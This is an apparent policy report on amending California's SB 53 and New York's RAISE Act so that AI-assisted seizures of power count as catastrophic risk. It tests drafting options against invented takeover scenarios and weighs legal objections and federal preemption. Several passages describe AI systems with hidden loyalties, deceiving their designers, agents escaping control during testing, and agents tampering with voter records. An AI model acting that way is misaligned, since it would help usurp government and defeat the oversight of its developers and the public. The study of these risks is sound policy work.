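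Set at grade C, the clause clearly covers case A, which damages representation, public administration and constitutional rights for what could be years. Whether it covers case B depends on how long the insider keeps control. If the agencies regain control within two days, the grade is low, even though the insider briefly held more power than most coup leaders ever do. The British method addresses this by scoring a reasonable worst case, in which the insider keeps control for months and the clause covers her. Case C damages only one function, but for a whole term of office, and assessors could easily disagree about the grade.

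The scale's main fault is that it measures damage without considering legality. Two weeks of the governor's curfew and postponed election would get a low grade. But many European governments restricted movement and gatherings for months during the coronavirus pandemic, and an assessor who applied the scale literally would have to grade that quite high. A model that helped a health department plan a lockdown could then count as a catastrophic risk. The campaign raises no such difficulty, because every institution works as usual.

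Someone would also have to write the scale, presumably the Office of Emergency Services in California, which already plans for disasters, and the new AI office in New York. Those officials serve under their state's governor, who might be the incumbent trying to seize power.

### Leaving room for harms of comparable severity

SB 1047 had a closing clause for other grave harms to "public safety and security" as severe as the ones it listed. A new version could state whether that phrase includes elected government, which was the main dispute about the old clause.

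> *Illustration:* or any other grave harm to public safety, public security or constitutional government that is of comparable severity

The advantage of this clause is that legislators don't have to foresee the method of the next takeover. A legislature that had listed coups and election fraud in 2025 might not have thought of a model that locks officials out of their own agencies, but the clause would cover it.

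Non-physical harm is difficult to compare with deaths or dollars. Deaths and dollars can be roughly compared with each other because US regulators put a dollar value on preventing a death when they weigh the costs of safety rules. The Department of Transportation uses roughly $13 million, so fifty-one deaths come to about $660 million, not far from the billion-dollar threshold. There is no such figure for a stolen election. Under SB 53 the company makes the first comparison, and it could sincerely conclude that a stolen governorship is less severe than fifty-one deaths. The attorney general might disagree, and a court would have little to guide it.

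Case A would be covered on almost any reading, and case B probably would be. Case C is doubtful unless the office is important. The lawful controls probably would not be covered, since few judges would find that a curfew they had just upheld was a grave harm to constitutional government, though the governor's opponents would certainly argue that it was.

Legislators could remove much of the doubt by adding an example to the open clause, such as "including the unlawful taking or keeping of control of a government". The example would settle the clear cases and indicate to courts how severe a harm must be, while the general wording could still cover takeovers that nobody has thought of.

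### Requiring reports of certain conduct, whatever the harm

The Hugging Face break-in drew attention to a different approach, listing conduct serious enough to report even if it does no measurable damage. OpenAI proposed a rule of this kind on 21 August 2026. It wants SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, quotes OpenAI's definition of such an incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential data. The definition sets no number of victims or dollar figure, and because of the word "could" an attempt may be enough. The break-in would very probably have met the definition. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development.

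These rules would go beyond reporting by requiring a company to watch its models all the time. OpenAI said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and Darren Kimura, an executive, thought competitors might find the cost harder to absorb (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

OpenAI's wording would do almost nothing to cover seizures of power. In case A, the systems don't bypass anyone's security. In case B, the agencies have given the model its access, and it misuses that access only after release. In case C, the agents do break into a third party's records, but they are released products, so the proposed monitoring of models in development would not cover them. Even if it did, the agents' purpose is to change the records, and a developer could argue that altering an entry in a voter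 roll does not compromise confidential information, since much of the roll is public in many states.

A trigger written for takeovers would have to cover altering and blocking as well as spying.

> *Illustration:* a frontier model alters or blocks election records or a government's official communications without permission from the body responsible for them

This would cover cases B and C with no need to judge the size of the harm, the office at stake or whether a person was supervising. It misses case A, because the government's own systems are following the orders of the person who runs the government. Neither the governor's emergency nor the campaign would trigger it.

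The clause would produce trivial reports. If a county clerk's AI assistant deleted duplicate entries that the clerk had no authority to delete, the developer would have to report it. According to California, OpenAI lost control of its agents more than eighty times during testing, so a rule without a harm threshold could produce many reports. Legislators could limit this by exempting changes that officials reverse within a day and that affect no vote.

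Such a trigger would fit most naturally as a fifth kind of critical safety incident. Developers would then have to report such incidents. Every large developer would also have to explain how it would notice its model tampering with an election, because under the text in AGORA, its framework must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

The reporting deadlines would need attention too. South Korea's martial law lasted about six hours, so even New York's seventy-two-hour limit could be too slow. A legislature that added takeovers to the list would also want the twenty-four-hour warning for imminent deaths and serious injuries to cover takeovers.

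### Listing protected interests

The broadest method is to name the things worth protecting and leave the details open.

> *Illustration:* or significant harm to civil liberties, fair elections or constitutional government

It easily covers all three takeovers, but also much else. Opponents of the governor would say that the curfew significantly harmed civil liberties, and they might be right, because a lawful measure can still harm liberty. The candidate's rivals would say that an election in which machines talk to every voter is not fair. Both the curfew and the election could then count as catastrophic risks.

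Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, used this method in a federal bill they introduced on the day Newsom signed SB 53. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require developers of models trained on more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, which would collect data on the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident". Such incidents include "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", as well as loss of control, scheming, threats to critical infrastructure and the risk that an adversary turns a system into a weapon. The definition also covers attempts and sets no casualty or dollar threshold for any of these incidents.

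Read literally, the "and" in the item on civil liberties requires all three things to erode at once, but a coup might leave the labour market untouched. Although a court would probably read it as "or", a state copying the text should change the word.

The other items cover the three cases surprisingly well. The bill defines scheming as deceiving a system's designers or operators, which covers the insider's model in case B. The bill probably covers case C too, because altering voter records threatens the reliability of election systems, which the federal government already treats as critical infrastructure.

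Case A could qualify as an erosion of civil liberties. It could also qualify as a loss of control, the definition of which includes a system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". If the developer has a rule against helping anyone seize power unlawfully, as Anthropic does, a model that keeps the losing president in office is breaking that rule even while it obeys its user. If the developer has no such rule, the same conduct would not count as a loss of control on this basis. This creates a poor incentive, because the more careful company would have the incident on its record.

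Vague wording would cause fewer problems in this bill than in SB 53, because government testers would decide what to look for. Under the state laws, each company would have to interpret "civil liberties" itself and could be fined for not following its own framework.

The European Union's AI Act is similarly broad, defining systemic risk partly by effects on "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". In 2025 a code of practice specified four risks that developers who sign it must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This suggests that companies need a second, more specific document before they can apply a general list. Harmful manipulation covers some election interference, but none of the four risks is a coup, so the more specific document can omit harms that the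 general wording covers.

### Missed cases and false alarms

The next table gives the results, assuming that each state has also made the supporting changes described after the table. "Missed" refers to takeovers and "false alarm" to lawful events.

| Wording | A: incumbent | B: insider | C: voter records | Lawful emergency | AI-run campaign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named outcome | Covered | Covered | Missed unless the race decides control of a branch | No alarm once courts uphold it, but uncertain beforehand | No alarm |
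| Severity scale, grade C or worse | Covered | Covered if assessors score the worst case | Doubtful | False alarm if restrictions last for months | No alarm |
| Comparable severity | Covered | Probably covered | Doubtful | False alarm unlikely | No alarm |
| Conduct trigger, OpenAI's wording | Missed | Missed | Missed | No alarm | No alarm |
| Conduct trigger for official records | Missed | Covered | Covered | No alarm | No alarm |
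| Protected interests, as illustrated | Covered | Covered | Covered | False alarm | False alarm |
| Protected interests, Hawley and Blumenthal's wording | Arguably covered | Covered | Probably covered | False alarm | No alarm |

No single clause gives the right result in every column. The named outcome and the trigger for official records work well together because the trigger picks up the voter records that the outcome may miss, and the outcome covers the incumbent. The outcome would also make developers assess the risk in advance, while the trigger would alert the state when something had happened. Together they raise no clear false alarm on the two controls, though a developer would still be uncertain about a contested emergency.

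These results are judgements about five invented events, and other examples would show other faults. A takeover by entirely lawful steps, such as a legislature packing the courts and redrawing every district, would not match the named outcome but might meet the severity scale.

### What else would have to change

None of the clauses that alter the definition would work well on its own, because the rest of the definition would still exclude most takeovers.

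| Method | Single incident | Human-oversight condition | Federal exclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named outcome | Widen it, or takeovers in stages stay outside | Keep it away from the new conduct item | Can stay, since the outcome already requires unlawful means |
| Severity scale | Widen it, because the grade depends on lasting damage | Add a conduct item without it | Extend it to lawful acts of state governments |
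| Comparable severity | No change if the clause stands apart from the rest, as in SB 1047 | No change on the same terms | Extend it to lawful acts of state governments |
| Conduct trigger | No change | No change | Add an equivalent, because the existing one applies only to catastrophic risk |
| Protected interests | Widen it | Add a conduct item without it | Extend it to lawful acts of state governments |

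To address the single-incident limit, legislators could restore the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from SB 53's July 2025 draft. This would cover takeovers that happen in stages, but it would also let harms from separate events add up for every other kind of catastrophic risk, including cyberattacks. A state could avoid this by applying the restored words only to the new outcome.

Removing the oversight condition would also make every theft or cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help listed conduct. A separate item for takeovers would avoid this by keeping the condition for ordinary crime.

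The exclusion for lawful federal activity is the most delicate of the three. Deleting it would bring ordinary military and intelligence work under the definition. The trigger for official records needs a similar exclusion, because an American agency might lawfully use a model to block a hostile government's communications. If the federal exclusion stays as it is, however, a developer could accept an incumbent's claim to be acting lawfully without checking it. Adding a sentence to the exclusion would help.

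> *Illustration:* an official's claim that an activity is lawful does not by itself make it lawful for the purposes of this section

This wouldn't tell a developer whether a particular order was legal. But the developer couldn't treat the opinion of the president's lawyers as settling the question, and its framework would have to explain how it would decide.

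## Arguments over widening the definition, and who could change it

Neither legislature has debated adding seizures of power to its AI law, and nobody appears to have published a case against doing so. Some of the objections below come from critics of SB 53, SB 1047 or state AI laws in general who had other dangers in mind. Others come from the wider debate about AI and political power, or from constitutional law, and have to be adapted to these two laws.

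### Objections made about state AI laws

In 2024 eight California members of Congress told Governor Newsom that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. In his veto message, Newsom demanded rules based on evidence. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has since held him to that standard, criticising the lack of an analytical foundation in an executive order he signed about eighteen months after the veto.

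The demand for evidence is harder to meet for seizures of power than for hacking, partly because evaluators have no accepted test of whether a model could help with a coup. A test of planning skill would flag any model that could run a hurricane evacuation, because coups and evacuations both depend on moving people and vehicles in the right order. A company could also publish a good score on a weak test and falsely reassure people.

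Supporters of a wider definition can answer that SB 53 is partly meant to produce the missing evidence. Ziosi describes a dilemma in which early rules may lock in bad policy and late ones leave society exposed. On this account, SB 53 eases the dilemma by making companies disclose what they know. Legislators may never get the evidence if they wait for it before asking anyone to look.

Developers could also run checks that don't require measuring a model's skill at coups. They can record who may use their strongest unreleased model and who may retrain it, and they can look for hidden loyalties. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what it was. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. The objective was not political, and a company's leaders could hide a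 deliberate loyalty more carefully, so the experiment is only early evidence that developers could find one.

A more practical worry is that a wider bill would fail. SB 1047 passed both chambers, but Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 then passed the Assembly by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to the San Francisco Public Press, after legislators had cut it back. Late amendments reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, according to the California State Assembly staff analysis. A sponsor could reasonably fear that a clause about coups would turn debate over a technical bill into an argument about Donald Trump and cause the whole bill to fail.

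SB 1047's defeat is weak evidence for the fear of a partisan fight. According to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*, the provisions rejected in California were limits on release, mandatory audits and a dedicated regulator. The definition of harm was not among them. Newsom's position has also changed. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including the "kill switch" he had vetoed. But the fear is reasonable regardless of what happened to SB 1047, and a sponsor could respond by putting the clause in a separate bill.

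Officials might also use the clause against their opponents. The commenter on *Guide to SB 1047* who thought courts could stretch "other grave harms" for political convenience raised a similar objection. The objection is stronger for attorneys general, who are elected in both states and would enforce the clause. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from four AI companies because some chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. An attorney general who could investigate companies for helping with "illegitimate" power might first investigate the company whose model a rival's campaign used.

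Bailey relied on a consumer protection law, so an official who wants to harass an AI company already has a way to do it. SB 53 would add little, because its fines are for failing to publish or report, making false statements, or breaking a framework that the company wrote itself. A clause limited to unlawful means would also help, because the attorney general would have to name the law that someone had broken or might break. None of this would stop an official from opening an investigation only for publicity.

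In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer object that a few large states are imposing their AI rules on the whole country. Their objection is to state AI laws in general, but it is stronger here because California would be deciding what counts as an unlawful takeover of the federal government. The Supreme Court has already limited what states can do in this area. In Trump v. Anderson (2024) it ruled that Colorado could not remove Trump from its ballot under the Constitution's ban on insurrectionists holding office, because states cannot enforce that ban against candidates for federal office.

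However, a wider definition would determine only what a company has to study and disclose, not who holds office. A regulator who does not work for the president is also an advantage when the risk is a self-coup.

### Objections from outside the debate over these laws

Deaths and financial losses can be counted, but there is no comparable way to establish that someone holds power illegitimately. In November 2019, President Evo Morales of Bolivia resigned after protests over a disputed election, when the head of the armed forces had suggested that he go. Scholars still disagree about whether this was a coup and whether the vote count was fraudulent. A company's safety staff will not be able to settle such a question in advance if experts can't settle it years later.

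Business groups made a related complaint, calling SB 53's whistleblower standard "inherently subjective". But the current definition already depends on judgement, because a developer has to estimate how many people a hypothetical pathogen would kill.

Most seizures of power are also easier to classify than Bolivia's. Few people doubt that General Abacha's takeover in Nigeria was a coup, and whether a seizure was "unlawful" is a narrower and more familiar legal question than whether it was "illegitimate". The objection still applies to contested emergencies and close elections, where a developer would be guessing at the classification.

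One argument against widening the definition is that insurrection, election fraud and monopoly are already illegal, so a new duty might only add paperwork. The White House took a similar approach in its March 2026 framework for AI legislation. According to Biometric Update, the framework would let states enforce general laws, such as those against fraud, but stop them from regulating AI development.

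Antitrust law looks like the best fit for a company that gathers too much power, but it has large gaps. A firm that wins a monopoly with a better product has done nothing illegal, and a firm that keeps its best model for its own executives may not be selling it in any market. Companies are also immune from antitrust liability when they lobby for laws that hurt their competitors, under Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr (1961). Antitrust courts ask whether a company has harmed competition, and a company could help overthrow a government without harming competition.

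The criminal laws fit the conduct better, but they punish plotters and do not require developers to look for the risk. Biological weapons were a crime long before SB 53 required companies to assess the risk from them.

Companies could also challenge a wider clause in court on free speech and vagueness grounds. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as extremism and foreign political interference. A duty to explain how a company handles "threats to democracy" would look similar, and a company could also argue that the phrase is too vague to give fair warning of what the law requires. A clause about unlawful takeovers would be safer against both challenges, because it concerns what a product might help someone do, and courts are more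 lenient about requiring companies to disclose facts about their own products. The outcome would still be uncertain, since courts apply the closest scrutiny to political subjects.

### The case for widening

Two of the main arguments for widening the definition come from the debate about AI and coups, and the last comes from the design of SB 53.

A lost democracy is hard to get back. Legislators can pass a stricter law after a cyberattack, but Peru's legislators had no chamber to pass one in after Fujimori closed Congress in 1992. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the first RAISE Act, criticised the veto of SB 1047 by telling Mission Local that in national security "you don't wait for an attack". His reasoning applies at least as well to an event that could remove the people who would respond to it.

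The history of coups is more hopeful than this suggests. Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans found in *Coups and Democracy* (2014) that most successful coups between 1991 and 2001 led to competitive elections within five years, while most earlier ones did not. Many juntas gave way because they needed foreign aid, or because their own officers and officials stopped cooperating.

AI could remove the second pressure by replacing the people who might stop cooperating. This forecast, from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is the main reason to think an AI-assisted coup would last longer than the coups of the 1990s.

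Punishment also works badly when the plotters win. Brazil's Supreme Court sentenced former president Jair Bolsonaro to more than 27 years in prison in September 2025 for plotting a coup after he lost an election, but his plot had failed. The generals who took power in Thailand in 2006 cleared themselves of liability within two weeks through an interim constitution.

American law against seizures of power is also weaker than it was. In Trump v. United States (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity for acts within their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent: "Organizes a military coup to hold onto power? Immune." The majority accused the dissenters of fear mongering. Lower courts have yet to work out where official acts end, but a president's lawyers would certainly claim immunity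 in a prosecution over a coup.

The critic's best answer is that SB 53's fines would be no use against someone who had already seized power either. That is true, but the law's duties apply earlier. An assessment serves its purpose if it leads a company to limit who can retrain its models before anyone tries to take power.

Finally, a mistake in the definition would do little harm, because the two laws mainly require companies to assess risks and disclose what they find. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained in November 2025 that a company could find a serious risk in a model already on the market and SB 53 would not require it to do anything about it. That limit is also a reason not to fear that a wider definition would stop companies from releasing useful models. The American Enterprise Institute favours mandatory transparency as a starting point, because the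 technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That reasoning applies well to takeovers, since nobody knows what form one would take.

The same point limits the benefit. A company could write that it does almost nothing about coups and still comply. Journalists and customers could read that, which would put some pressure on the company, but the state could not demand more.

### Who can change the definition

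| Who | What they can do | Could they add seizures of power? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California Department of Technology | Recommend updates to three definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027 | No, and the law does not ask for its advice on this |
| New York's AI office | Recommend any change in a yearly report from 2028, and make rules | It can recommend this, but probably can't do it by rule |
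| Governors | Direct state agencies and, in California, call a special session | Not by order |
| Either legislature | Amend its own law | Yes |
| California voters | Pass a ballot initiative | Yes, but New York has no such process |
| Congress | Set a national definition or override state laws | Yes, and it could also undo a state's addition |

The table omits cities and counties because a late amendment to SB 53, listed in the California State Assembly analysis, bars local regulation of frontier models.

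California's review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies the law covers, but not the definition of "catastrophic risk". When Mission Local asked about the Hugging Face break-in, Newsom's spokesperson said SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is true of the companies it covers, but the law has no similar process for updating the harms it covers. As Americans for Responsible Innovation noted, though, California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, so passing an amendment is far easier there than in Congress.

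New York's process is wider. From January 2028, the AI office must report every year on critical safety incidents, anything else it considers relevant to frontier model safety, and any "recommended updates to this article". Under the New York State Senate text, the report goes to the governor and to both parties' leaders in each chamber, so a governor who disliked a recommendation about seizures of power could not easily keep it from the opposition.

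### How far New York's rulemaking power reaches

Section 1429 of the rewritten RAISE Act lets the office adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The clearest use of that power is to explain words the legislature left undefined. For example, the office could define "single incident" to include connected steps under one plan, which would help the law cover takeovers that happen in stages.

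A bolder rule could define the "user" of a government's AI system as the government rather than the person in charge. The incumbent's takeover in case A would then be on the list of conduct, although it would still cause too little harm to meet the definition.

The office almost certainly cannot add a third kind of harm. In Boreali v. Axelrod (1987), New York's highest court struck down smoking rules that a state health council had written after legislators failed to agree on a law. It held that the council had made a policy choice that belonged to the legislature. The legislature chose to count casualties and property, so adding the loss of self-government would be the same kind of policy choice.

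Another sentence in section 1429 is more promising. The office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if that would help safety and transparency. The examples are information after an incident, plans for sharing information, and copies of frameworks, but the office is not limited to these. The sentence does not mention catastrophic risk and requires only consistency with the act's underlying purpose, which the legislature's findings describe partly as care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

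The office could therefore try to make large developers report who can use their strongest unreleased models, or hand over the results of any audits for hidden loyalties. A developer would reply that the findings are about catastrophic risk and that permission to "consider" a requirement is not permission to impose one. The second objection is weak because the preceding sentence of the statute authorises rules, but the first is stronger. The office would have a stronger legal case for requesting information a company already had than for ordering a new study of coups.

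### Plans for 2027

Leathley (2026) reported on a late October Assembly hearing about SB 53 in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills as soon as the legislature returned. Earlier that month, Anthropic had written to Newsom that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks.

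Newsom released his own proposals on 18 November in a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. It calls for the state to have power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). The article added that he was ready to call legislators back but needed their leaders to agree. The campaign site AI Special Session's *Newsom* page describes another proposal, a standby power to cap AI research done by AI once it creates a material risk of catastrophe. The campaigners want the cap immediately, which the report advises against.

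Xavier Becerra will succeed Newsom as governor in January. At the start of December, Newsom was planning an executive order to help agencies implement new AI safety laws faster once they pass (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). Such an order cannot change a definition in a statute. The legislature could change one in a special session, but only if the subject is among those the governor names when calling the session.

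Like these plans, criticism of the final law from Wiener and from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode concerns how the state checks companies and what it can make them do. While running for Congress, Wiener told Mission Local that people who had called SB 1047's risks science fiction were wrong. SB 53 lacks that bill's outside audits and kill switch, and Calvin said mandatory audits could have helped prevent incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Neither asked for a wider list of harms.

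None of these plans, nor New York's proposed second act, would add seizures of power to the definition.

If California ties a shutdown power to the present definition, the state could shut down a model that might help make a nerve agent, but not one loyal to its maker's chief executive unless violence was likely. That gap would matter more than it does under a disclosure law, but widening the definition would also be riskier, because officials could shut down models on political grounds. Legislators could avoid that risk by using the wider definition only for assessment and reporting.

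### Federal preemption

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws, but as of early December 2026 it had not done so for frontier AI. The president cannot do it alone. Trump's December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court but did not cancel any. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes both active federal opposition to state frontier laws and growing agreement among the states that developers should publish safety frameworks.

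Members of Congress have produced several drafts:

- In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would override state laws for three years. The draft includes its own requirements for frontier models, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws.
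- On 23 July Obernolte and Scott Franklin, with Trahan as a cosponsor, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
- In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.

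Supporters of federal rules disagree about how much state law to override. LawAI, a legal research group, called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he still prefers federal regulation.

Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the state patchwork to survive the midterms but thinks a federal standard could follow. Trump could veto a bill, as Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The most likely federal law is therefore one in which Democrats accept some preemption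 in return for stronger national rules. If a state widened its definition in 2027, federal preemption might soon undo the change.

Federal rules could also replace part of New York's law without preempting it. Under the New York State Senate text, the office may let developers report incidents under a federal standard if that standard is substantially equivalent to New York's or stricter. If New York added takeovers to its list of critical safety incidents and the federal standard left them out, the federal standard might no longer be substantially equivalent. If so, the office would have to withdraw its permission, and developers would have to report to New York under the state's rules.

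A federal definition that included seizures of power would cover every state and end the complaint that California is governing the country. It would work well against a company's own leaders or an outside hacker, but much less well against a self-coup, because the president appoints the heads of the agencies that would enforce it.
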